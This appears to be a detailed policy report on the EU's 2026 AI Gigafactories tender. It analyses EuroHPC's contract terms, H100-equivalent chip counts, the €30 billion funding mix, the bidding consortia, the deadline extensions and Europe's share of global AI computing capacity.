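EuroHPC will sign a six-and-a-half-year framework contract with each winner, covering up to 18 months to set up the site and five years of operation. This contract contains the general terms, and the orders come in separate contracts. The parties sign the first of these, for phase 1, at the same time as the framework contract. Phase 2 begins only if the EU has more money available, and the consortium then has up to 12 months to expand.

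EuroHPC will use half of the compute time it orders at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, for ready-to-use services such as AI models that a small company or public office can use without specialists. The rest is for researchers and developers who want to build, train or adapt their own models. The operator only has to make its best efforts to provide enough processors together for an exceptionally large job, such as training a big model, so a public buyer has no firm right to a large block of chips at a particular time.

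Eighteen member states have signed up to the joint purchase. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* (2026) sorts them into three groups:

- Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland are taking part in the call for medium sites.
- Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden are contributing to medium sites.
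- Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are taking part in the call for large sites.

The countries "taking part" are probably the ones that want to host a site. France has promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from the project selected on its territory, the amount it needs to match the EU in phase 1 of a medium site. Several countries can also share the cost, as in EuroHPC's example for a large site, where one state contributes €120 million and another €80 million.

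To win a contract, a project needs both a good bid and a host country that has firmly committed to pay its share of phase 1. If a country has money for only one site, EuroHPC cannot choose a second one there, however highly it scores. EuroHPC can place good projects that are not selected on a reserve list for a year, and can extend the list by up to another year, in case more money becomes available.

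Under the regulation, a country had to make its commitment before the call opened. In the June presentation, EuroHPC treated these initial amounts as indicative and planned to make them binding six weeks before the deadline for bids. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), it has since extended the deadline, partly because governments needed more time to approve their budgets.

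### How many chips is a gigafactory?

Published minimum chip counts for a single gigafactory range from 25,000 to 100,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 for each site. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 and three with at least 100,000. EuroHPC's June presentation also includes minimums of 25,000 and 40,000.

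The two phases explain most of the gap. A medium site needs 25,000 to open and a large site needs 40,000, rising to 75,000 and 100,000 after they expand in phase 2. Open Future's figures are therefore correct for phase 2, but "at least 100,000" is true only of the three large sites after expansion.

Expansion beyond phase 1 depends on money that the EU does not yet have. A medium gigafactory that never got past phase 1 could be about the size of JUPITER, Europe's largest AI factory, which EuroHPC estimates has a capacity of around 24,000 H100-equivalents. The Council had in mind sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. Bidders must submit binding plans to reach that scale, but the time allowed for the expansion begins only when the extra public money is available.

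The unit of measurement is another source of confusion. EuroHPC counts chips by their equivalent in Nvidia H100s, but readers could reasonably have taken the Commission's April 2025 description of gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors to mean 100,000 of the newest chips. EuroHPC counts one Nvidia GB300 chip, in the standard 72-chip system, as 4.55 H100s, and one Vera Rubin chip, in a similar system, as 7.26.

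| Minimum in H100-equivalents | If all are GB300 | If all are Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | About 5,500 chips | About 3,400 chips |
| 40,000 | About 8,800 chips | About 5,500 chips |
| 75,000 | About 16,500 chips | About 10,300 chips |
| 100,000 | About 22,000 chips | About 13,800 chips |

A large gigafactory could thus meet its final target with fewer physical chips than JUPITER has today. Counting performance makes more sense than treating chips of different generations as equal, and it lets EuroHPC compare bids that use chips from different suppliers. But "100,000 chips" then describes an amount of computing power measured in 2022 technology, which will look smaller as chips improve.

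EuroHPC calculates the conversion from technical specifications instead of timing real AI tasks. For each chip, it combines processing speed and memory speed at several levels of numerical precision. Less precise arithmetic is faster and often good enough for AI. The least precise formats, which use four bits per number, carry 22.5% of the weight. The H100 scores zero on these because it does not support them, so newer chips gain an advantage in the calculation that may matter little when training a model in more precise formats.

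Most bidders will probably aim above the minimum, because EuroHPC gives more points for more chips. To earn full marks for size, a medium site needs 50,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 100,000 in phase 2, while a large site needs 70,000 and 200,000.

### Where the €30 billion comes from

The headline figure consists of up to €10 billion in public money, half from the EU and half from national governments, and €20 billion in private money, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site. The table breaks the total down further.

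| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | €1 billion | Available, but EuroHPC has not yet signed contracts |
| Participating states, phase 1 | €1 billion | Must be firm before EuroHPC awards a contract |
| EU, next budget | €4 billion | Depends on decisions for 2028–2034 |
| Participating states, phase 2 | €4 billion | Indicative |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Expected |

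The EU's €1 billion consists of €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. This total is about 3% of the headline figure, or about 7% with the matching national money.

The €4 billion is an estimate. Before EuroHPC can promise it, the EU has to agree its budget for 2028–2034, decide which programmes will pay, and set up a successor to EuroHPC. The consortia would also have to meet the terms of their contracts. EuroHPC acknowledged in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that most of the public money would come from the next budget.

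The €20 billion is a forecast of what companies and investors will contribute, and some of it might not be private. EuroHPC's June presentation lists public institutions and national promotional banks, which are state-backed lenders, among the possible investors in a consortium. Bidders can also include support from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, or from the InvestAI initiative in their financial plans. Public bodies may also provide land, buildings or staff, provided the bidder declares this and it complies with EU state aid rules.

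The private €20 billion has to pay for construction, and the public €10 billion arrives afterwards as income, so adding the two is also misleading. If the seven sites cost €30 billion to build, the consortia would have to provide all of it first and could then earn back up to €10 billion from public customers.

### An invented example

A medium-sized gigafactory might cost €4 billion, including €2.5 billion for computing equipment. These figures are invented, but the total is in line with EuroHPC's estimate that each gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion in investment.

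The EU can buy compute time worth up to 17% of €2.5 billion, or €425 million, which is within its €500 million limit for a medium site. The participating states match this amount.

| | Amount | Share of equipment cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU purchase | €425 million | 17% | About 11% |
| National purchase | €425 million | 17% | About 11% |
| Total public purchase | €850 million | 34% | About 21% |
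| Public purchase in phase 1 | €200 million | 8% | 5% |

Public buyers therefore pay the equivalent of a third of the cost of the equipment, or about a fifth of the cost of the site. Only the phase 1 money, 5% of the site's cost, could be firmly committed at the start. The other €650 million depends on the next EU budget and on matching funds from the states.

The operator still has to raise the full €4 billion. If it received the €850 million in equal quarterly payments over five years, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, those payments would be worth about €670 million on the day the site opened. EuroHPC said in its earlier answers that it planned to account for the cost of capital so that a purchase would be worth as much as a construction grant. In the tender, it simply limits the purchase to 17% of the equipment cost. The operator also has to pay for the electricity and staff needed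 to deliver the compute time.

The first €200 million would buy the use of around 1,500 chips day and night for five years, based on the prices in EuroHPC's hypothetical example of how to compare bids. In that example, an hour on one chip costs €2.50 for development services and €3.50 for ready-to-use services. With half of the time going to each, the average is €3, so €200 million buys about 67 million chip-hours. If the site opened with 5,500 GB300 chips, the minimum for phase 1, 1,500 chips would be just over a quarter of its capacity.

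The 17% cap could also keep a site from getting the full amount on offer. A medium site needs €588 million of equipment in phase 1 before 17% of the cost reaches €100 million. With 5,500 GB300s, that is about €107,000 per chip, including its share of storage, networks and cooling. If the equipment costs less, the consortium has to install more of it or accept less public money.

The gap is wider for large sites. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU over both phases, a consortium would need about €5.9 billion of computing equipment, more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as the minimum investment for an entire gigafactory. A €5 billion site with the same share of equipment as in the example would qualify for about €530 million.

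The seven sites would need about €29.4 billion of equipment between them for all to receive the maximum. This is close to the €30 billion headline figure. Subtracting €10 billion of public purchases leaves €19.4 billion, which may be how the Commission estimated private investment. If so, the estimate excludes buildings and running costs, and private investors would face a higher bill. But the Commission could equally have based its estimate on a cost of €4–5 billion per site, which gives €28–35 billion for seven sites.

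### The customers who pay for the rest

In the example, public customers would cover only about a fifth of the site's cost, so the operator needs other customers to pay for most of it. EuroHPC wants evidence that these customers exist. Bidders can offer letters of intent or signed contracts, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by the European digital policy group Open Future.

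EuroHPC allows global cloud companies to become anchor customers, including non-European hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can run their part of the site independently, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from some of the rules meant to keep gigafactories under European control. The operator must still screen all users, including those who come through a hyperscaler.

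Open Future sees a contradiction in this. The EU wants gigafactories to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies, but those companies are among the few customers large enough to make the sites profitable. Data-centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because such contracts bring a faster return on investment.

EuroHPC says hyperscalers can help a site get started while European demand grows. The company leading the consortium must be under European control, and bidders must present a plan, with dates, for attracting a wider range of European customers. Representatives of the Commission and the funding governments must also approve any major change in a site's ownership or purpose.

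These safeguards deal with who controls a gigafactory but do not create European demand for it. A consortium has to decide whether to borrow billions before it knows how many European customers it will have or whether the EU will fund phase 2. A long contract with a hyperscaler removes much of that uncertainty, so hyperscalers become more attractive as customers when public funding is less certain.

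## The search for gigafactory bidders

The 76 expressions of interest that the Commission cited in April 2026 were almost a year old. The Commission and EuroHPC had invited them on 9 April 2025, the day the action plan came out, and accepted them until 20 June. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* describes this as a consultation. It bound neither the respondents nor the EU, and a group could propose a site and a budget before it had raised any money.

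The groups also responded before they knew the terms. In July 2025 EuroHPC JU was still discussing what the formal call should contain, and a consortium could still hope for a construction grant. EuroHPC opened the tender a year later, and it offers no such grant. The strong interest in 2025 did lead the EU to raise the number of sites it would support from five to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

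A formal bid is much harder to make, because EuroHPC JU will consider only projects whose host country has committed money in writing. The 2025 responses covered 16 member states, but only ten seem to want to host a site now. Romania, for example, has a consortium for a Black Sea gigafactory, according to Lockwood. But Romania is not among the 18 countries that signed up to the joint purchase, so as things stand the project cannot bid.

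The members of a consortium must also have a combined average annual turnover of more than €200 million and recent experience of building and running a data centre of at least 5 megawatts. They must provide evidence that they control the land and can get enough power, along with a financing plan for independent experts to check.

### The groups preparing bids

EuroHPC treats bids as confidential, so what is known about the field comes mainly from companies, governments and the press.

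The Spanish group brings together the national government, the regional government of Catalonia, the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander and the AI company Multiverse Computing. It wants to build its gigafactory at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. According to Lockwood's overview of the consortia, the site would have an initial capacity of 54 megawatts, with options to expand to 179. Telefónica leads the group and is due to provide 10–15% of the capital for the roughly €4 billion project.

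Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reported in September that the Spanish bid was far from meeting the EU's deadlines. At the end of November, the Spanish group was still aiming for one of the three large sites, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

Portugal's state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering the country's project in Sines, an Atlantic port where submarine data cables come ashore. In June the government approved up to €200 million for compute time in the first phase, and it expects EuroHPC to match that amount, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The government values the whole project at around €4 billion. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce expects it to attract German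 investors but worries about bureaucracy. Slow permits would be a serious problem because a winner has at most 18 months from signing the contract to get its site ready.

It is unclear whether Spain and Portugal are preparing one bid or two. The Portugal Brief describes a joint Iberian bid. Lockwood also lists the two countries as partners, but gives Móra la Nova as the site. El Derecho, however, names no Portuguese member of the Spanish consortium.

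EuroHPC JU treats a bid with sites in several countries as a single project with a single limit on EU funding, and it divides its purchase between the sites. In a joint bid, Sines and Móra la Nova would share up to €200 million from the EU in the first phase. Portugal would have to bid separately to get the full €200 million it is counting on.

In France, Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, leads a consortium called AION. Its partners include the supercomputer maker Bull, the chip designer SiPearl, the AI platform Hugging Face and two public bodies, the supercomputing agency GENCI and the research institute Inria. AION eventually wants 200 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 288,000 H100 chips, according to Lockwood. France has signed up for the medium-sized category, in which a bid gets the maximum score for size at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. AION would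 get no extra points or EU money for the remaining 188,000, so it would need private customers to pay for them.

Germany has at least three groups:

- Deutsche Telekom has discussed a partnership with the Canadian investment company Brookfield. The retail group Schwarz may also be involved.
- The construction company Hochtief has a consortium that recently lost two members, Vodafone and the cloud and web-hosting company Ionos. Seyfferth (2026), in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium*, reported their departure on 4 December, citing the business newspaper Handelsblatt.
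- The state of Bavaria is leading a project called Blue Swan near Schweinfurt. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre would operate the site, and the developer Investa is the construction partner.

EuroHPC JU's rules give partners with doubts a reason to leave before the deadline. All members of a joint bid are liable for the whole contract. If the membership changes after the deadline but before the contract is signed, EuroHPC JU will reject the bid, with a few exceptions such as a takeover. Hochtief can still look for replacements until the deadline.

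A Nordic and Baltic group led by Nokia wants to build next to the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and would compete for one of the four medium sites. Five countries are likely to compete for the three large sites, so if each enters its own valid bid, at least two will miss out.

### Three extensions in six weeks

EuroHPC originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. It has since moved the deadline three times, and the two categories now have different dates.

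| Date of announcement or report | Deadline for medium sites (lot 1) | Deadline for large sites (lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| 22 October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| 30 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The 4 February 2027 deadline therefore applies only to medium sites. EuroHPC JU chose it to give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The latest extension, for large sites, is meant to give bidders more time to prepare, according to a Europa Press report carried by El Derecho. Both categories were still open in early December 2026.

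When EuroHPC announced the February deadline, it also told bidders in both categories to re-enter their bids through new links, even if they had already submitted them.

On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed the deadline after receiving no bids. But bidders still had three weeks left at that point and little reason to submit early, since they could use the time to look for more partners, customers and lenders. The lack of bids suggests that no consortium had finished its proposal, but it doesn't show that nobody wanted to take part.

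The deadline extensions are better evidence of difficulty. EuroHPC moved the deadline three times in less than six weeks, once because governments did not have their money ready and once because bidders needed more time.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and to see construction begin that year, according to El Derecho. That looks ambitious for the medium sites, because their bids, each up to 300 pages long, are not due until February, and technical and financial experts must then assess them. The delay does not yet threaten the EU's €1 billion for the first phase, which comes from a budget that runs until the end of 2027.

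### Deutsche Telekom's objection

On 9 November Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. According to Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*, Höttges said the original plan was for 30–35% guaranteed use, but this applied only to the computing part of a site. In practice, he said, an operator could count on 10–15% at most. He also said operators would have to reserve 60% of their capacity for the public sector, which would leave expensive equipment idle. He said Telekom's investors could not currently finance a gigafactory on these terms.

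The 30–35% is close to a figure in the tender. Together, the EU and national governments can buy compute time worth up to 34% of the cost of the computing equipment. But this is a spending limit, and EuroHPC doesn't guarantee that they will use any particular share of a site.

The share of computing time that public buyers can purchase depends on the cost of the equipment and the operator's price. A chip that runs continuously for five years provides 43,800 hours of computing. At €3 an hour, the average price in EuroHPC's hypothetical example for a medium site, those hours would cost about €131,000. If the equipment costs €50,000 per chip, public buyers can spend up to 34% of that amount, or €17,000, which buys about 13% of the chip's time.

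| Equipment cost per chip | Maximum public purchase | Share of chip's time over five years |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 | €13,600 | 10% |
| €50,000 | €17,000 | 13% |
| €60,000 | €20,400 | 16% |
| €107,000 | €36,400 | 28% |

Höttges's estimate of 10–15% is therefore plausible if equipment costs roughly €40,000–60,000 per chip. The last row uses the cost at which the smallest possible medium site would qualify for the full first-phase purchase. A higher hourly price would reduce the public share. A much larger site would also reduce it, because the EU's contribution is also capped at a fixed amount.

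The claim about holding 60% of capacity is harder to match to the tender. EuroHPC JU says that at large sites, 60% of the compute time public buyers order is for building and training AI models. Those orders cover only part of a site's capacity, and EuroHPC JU's description of them does not ask operators to reserve 60% of a site for public buyers.

Höttges may have had in mind the detailed contract terms or the rule on exceptionally large jobs. Keeping chips free for such jobs could be costly, though the rule requires only best efforts from the operator.

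Outsiders can't easily check what Telekom's investors would accept, and as a possible bidder, the company has an interest in better terms. It had not yet made an investment decision. Höttges said that Germany needed one or more gigafactories but that Telekom did not necessarily need one. He wanted to build one for Germany, in Bavaria, if it could make money.

EuroHPC had already defended the terms in July, arguing in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) that the public purchase would greatly reduce the risk for investors and help bring in private money. It has deliberately kept the public role small because it wants gigafactories to survive long-term without public operating subsidies. EuroHPC and Höttges may therefore not disagree much about the size of the guarantee, but they do disagree about whether it is large enough to persuade investors.

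A year earlier, Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, had argued that the Commission was treating a shortage of computing power as the main obstacle to AI in Europe, but that the gigafactories' success would depend on whether enough customers wanted to use them. One of the two business models it suggested involved securing an anchor customer.

Telekom's own AI data centre in Munich offers some evidence about demand. It opened in February 2026, five months before the gigafactory tender, so Telekom did not need the EU's purchase guarantee to build it. The first stage cost about €1 billion. By November it was sold out, according to Bernhard, and Telekom was spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips and bring the site to 20 megawatts. Customers include Siemens, Daimler Truck and several smaller technology companies. Developers are training a German language model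 called Soofi there.

The Munich site shows that a European company can fill a fairly large AI data centre with industrial customers. Its 20 megawatts are within the range EuroHPC expects for a gigafactory's first phase, which is 15–30 megawatts for a medium site and 20–50 for a large one. But the minimum for the second phase is 120 or 150 megawatts, depending on the size of the site.

Ferri Abolhassan, the Telekom board member in charge of its IT services business, said he had enough demand to equip six or seven more floors. He said he could find money, land and even electricity, but everyone offering them asked whether he could fill the site and earn the money back. Some of the chips have been harder to sell than others. Choosing chips that are hard to sell is a particular risk for a gigafactory, because its operator has to choose much of the hardware before it knows who most of its customers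 will be.

### Hyperscalers and American chips

Critics also question whether the gigafactories will make Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies. The EU wants Europe to develop advanced AI "on its own infrastructure", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But foreign companies can take part as partners, customers and suppliers, and EuroHPC has different rules for each role.

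The rules are strictest for running a site. The site must be in the EU, and the company leading the bid must be under European control. Qualified staff working in the EU must carry out critical operations such as system administration and data handling. EuroHPC JU also bars bidders from subcontracting core technical work or data processing to companies based outside the EU.

The other members of a consortium can be companies from EuroHPC's participating states, countries associated with the main EU funding programmes, members of the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), or countries with certain technology agreements. This allows companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India to take part but excludes Chinese ones, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026). EuroHPC says it accepts companies from outside the EU because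 the EU market might not offer everything needed to set up and run a gigafactory, and that this decision sets no precedent for future tenders.

The rules are looser for anchor customers, which can include American hyperscalers. These companies can decide how to handle their users' data.

In March 2026, before the tender opened, the industry group EAIF (2026) warned against letting non-European hyperscalers dominate the consortia or benefit from publicly funded computing capacity. If that happened, it argued, Europe would have spent billions "reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome". The tender partly addresses this concern, because non-European hyperscalers cannot lead a consortium. But the ready-to-use services that public buyers order can include commercial AI models, and EuroHPC does not say these must be European. Some public money could therefore still reach foreign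 AI companies.

Open Future sees a contradiction in relying on hyperscalers, and it also questions the assumption that Europe will need computing sites this large. European companies and researchers might need smaller models or a different kind of infrastructure. Open Future argues that by building very large sites in advance, the EU is steering European AI towards uses that need them.

The bidders' plans for attracting more European customers will be an important safeguard, but only if EuroHPC holds operators to them after the sites open. A hyperscaler may want a long contract, and an operator will find it hard to give up that income to make room for smaller customers.

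Europe's dependence on American chips is harder to avoid, and Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the gigafactories will still use them. The Commission has announced letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware, and presents them as part of the EU's recent trade deal with the United States, according to El Derecho. All 11 entries on EuroHPC's list of sample chips for comparing bids are from Nvidia, AMD or Google.

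EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European chips by the second phase but does not require them. It is stricter about software, expecting each site to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs, open source where possible, within four years of opening.

A foreign cloud company can cut off a customer's access, whereas chips that an operator already owns would keep working even if their foreign manufacturer stopped selling to Europe. But the operator would still need spare parts, software updates and, for the second phase, tens of thousands of additional H100-equivalents.

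The scoring also gives bidders more reason to focus on finances than on independence. EuroHPC's main criterion for strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty is worth 6 of the 100 points in the final score, compared with 20 for financial feasibility. Independence also counts in some of the technical criteria, and a bid that scores too low on the main sovereignty criterion is rejected. Above that minimum, however, a reliable contract with an American hyperscaler could gain a bid more points for its finances than it loses on sovereignty.

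The case for this approach is that a site under European control with some American customers is better for Europe than no site at all. European companies would have another place to buy computing power, and the operator would gain experience of running a very large AI site. Telekom's Munich data centre partly supports this argument. It runs on Nvidia chips, so even a successful European operator depends on American hardware. But its named customers are mostly industrial and technology companies, and none is a hyperscaler, which suggests that a site the size of a gigafactory's first phase may not need a hyperscaler as a customer.

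## How much computing power this adds

AI factories and gigafactories differ so much in size that counting them is a poor way to estimate computing power. Seven gigafactories would add far more computing power than the factories have, but most of it would come in a second phase for which the EU has no money so far.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

The simplest measure of a site's computing power is its number of chips, but chips differ so much that analysts, like EuroHPC, often convert them into H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. EuroHPC's formula also includes memory speed, so comparisons between the two units are approximate.

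The third measure is electrical power, in megawatts. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) explains that a site's power supply limits how much computing it can run. Outsiders can also estimate power when a company keeps its chip numbers secret, for instance from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch's estimates are for "IT power", the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. With cooling and other equipment, a site needs roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as much.

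These estimates have wide margins. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in the United States, at about 946 megawatts. About 80% of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts for Colossus 2.

Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI site in September 2026. By November, Epoch AI ranked it second, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. But Colossus 2 may still have more computing power. In June, Epoch projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, compared with around 820,000 at New Carlisle.

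The gap between the units is even wider for Chinese hardware. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 112,000 chips, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) rates them at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using 170 megawatts. That is under 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 should have nearly 1,200 when it is finished.

### What the AI factories have

EuroHPC's count from January 2026 is the best starting point for estimating the AI factories' computing power. It covers eight supercomputers already in use and three newer ones that were about to start. Most of the newer machines' processors are in JUPITER, which EuroHPC rates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one per processor.

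The older processors are harder to convert to H100 equivalents. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, has about a third of the H100's peak speed. In the range below, each older processor therefore counts as between a third of an H100 and a whole one.

| Machines | Processors | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Eight in use in January 2026 | 30,324 | 10,000–30,000 |
| JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius | 27,104 | About 27,000 |
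| Total | 57,428 | 37,000–57,000 |

The total is generous to the AI factories, because it includes Arrhenius and two older supercomputers that EuroHPC does not list as serving one.

EuroHPC has published few processor counts for its future machines, so any estimate has to start from their cost. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2 to eventually have 1.824 million H100-equivalents and cost $58 billion. That is about €28,000 per H100-equivalent at the exchange rate Shelton (2026) uses in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*.

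At this price, the €2.6 billion for the AI factories and antennas would buy about 93,000 H100-equivalents if all of it went on hardware. But some of the money goes on staff and services. If half goes on hardware, it would buy about 46,000. The middle of that range is roughly 70,000. Adding the range to the existing machines gives a total of 80,000 to 150,000.

This estimate is rough. EuroHPC buys in much smaller quantities than SpaceX and may pay more per chip. On the other hand, the French supercomputer Alice Recoque is probably additional to the estimate, because EuroHPC was planning it before choosing the French AI factory.

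### Would the gigafactories double Europe's capacity?

When the EU opened the gigafactory tender in July 2026, the Commission said that the gigafactories and the existing AI factories would together more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz. Neither Quartz nor Stan, who reports a similar claim, gives a figure for current capacity.

The Commission must have been counting private data centres. If it had meant only publicly funded machines, the gigafactories would multiply capacity about fivefold as soon as they opened, even at their minimum size.

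There are two ways to estimate the starting point:

- The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026. Europe has about 5% of the world's capacity, or 750,000.
- Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by a group of AI policy researchers, expects Europe to have about 2 gigawatts (2,000 megawatts) by the end of 2026. It puts the world at about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, which works out at 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, Europe would have 1 million.

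The table compares these figures with what the tender asks for. The last column also includes 70,000 H100-equivalents for the planned AI factory machines.

| Stage of the gigafactories | Four medium sites | Three large sites | Total | Increase in Europe's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, minimum | 100,000 | 120,000 | 220,000 | 29–39% |
| Phase 1, full marks for size | 200,000 | 210,000 | 410,000 | 48–64% |
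| Phase 2, minimum | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 67–89% |
| Phase 2, full marks for size | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | 107–143% |

Capacity more than doubles only in the last row. The Commission's claim is therefore plausible for seven finished gigafactories well above the minimum size, but not for the sites as they open. The European figures include Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's capacity is smaller. If the EU had less than about 670,000 H100-equivalents in July, the phase 2 minimum would more than double its capacity.

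The €30 billion budget gives a similar estimate. If all of it went into construction, it would pay for about 1.07 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost.

The claim also compares future gigafactories with today's capacity, but private companies will keep building in the meantime. At Sines in Portugal, where the government wants a gigafactory, the cloud company Nscale already has a site that serves Microsoft. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and expects it to reach 470,000 by the end of September 2027. That would be more than twice the phase 1 minimum for all seven gigafactories combined, and it would be available before their phase 1 capacity.

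American sites are larger still. In phase 2, the seven gigafactories together need at least 930 megawatts of power for computing, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now. A large gigafactory needs at least 100,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's leading data centres had that many in mid-2024.

### Europe's share and the 15% proposal

Several publications put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* puts the United States' share at 80%. Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* puts the EU alone at 5% and the United States at nearly 75%. These estimates are not independent, because the Centre for Future Generations and the Europe 2031 group, which Semafor was reporting on, both draw on Epoch's data.

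Europe's share of global computing capacity has probably been falling since early 2025, when it was 6–7%. Europe 2031 projects that the share will recover to 8% in 2028 and then drop to just over 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow about tenfold, to almost 21 gigawatts, but the global total would reach around 370 gigawatts.

One weakness of the Commission's target to at least triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years is that it isn't tied to global growth. The target covers all data centres, but if Europe's AI capacity only tripled by 2031 while the world's grew twelvefold, Europe's share would fall to just over 1%. In July 2025, RAND Europe (2025) advised the Commission to set its targets as a percentage of global AI capacity instead.

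Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed in his blueprint of 30 November 2026 that Europe should have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. This is still a recommendation, which the Commission says it will review, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), although NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) describes it as a target the EU has set. A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same figure in September, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

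Tripling Europe's share of world capacity to 15% would mean increasing its own capacity much more than threefold, because world capacity is also growing. The Europe 2031 forecast implies a world total of about 300 gigawatts in 2030, and 15% of that is around 44 gigawatts, or about 22 times the capacity Europe is likely to have at the end of 2026. The seven gigafactories would provide only about 3% of the 44 gigawatts, even counting the power used for cooling.

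The extra capacity would cost €1.0–1.2 trillion at the rate of Colossus 2, which works out at about €33 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The range depends on how much of the power goes to cooling. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has put the cost of keeping up with AI at around €500 billion, most of it private money, and that sum is also supposed to cover energy and the mining of minerals for chips. Cheaper hardware or slower growth elsewhere would narrow the gap, and companies already plan to build part of the capacity without any new policy.

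The extra capacity would take time and suitable sites as well as money. Large data centres take years to build, so Europe 2031 expects that even with a decision in 2026, most of it would arrive in 2030 or 2031. The group thinks the best sites are in places with plenty of fossil-free electricity, such as the Nordic countries, France, Spain and Portugal. Old industrial areas in Germany and Poland could also work, because some already have very large grid connections.

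Chip supply is another limit, because manufacturers are already producing close to their maximum. Most chips for Europe would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In the group's 15% scenario, which has a 2031 deadline, the American share falls by around nine percentage points. Part of the plan is to attract more investment from American AI companies. Europe could therefore reach 15% with American companies owning many of the data centres, which would make it less independent than a 15% share implies.

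### What the delay costs

Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends in May 2028 at the latest. If EuroHPC signs the first gigafactory contract in early 2027 and the winner takes the full 18 months allowed, the site will open between July and September 2028.

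The world's computing capacity will have grown a great deal by then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, the computing power sold each quarter will be 2^(m/9) times as large after m months.

| Period | Length | Growth in quarterly chip sales |
|---|---|---|
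| From the last planned date for the call (end of 2025) to the actual call | 7 months | 1.7 times |
| Extension of the deadline for medium sites | Nearly 3 months | 1.2 times |
| From the call in July 2026 to the first opening | 24–26 months | 6–7 times |

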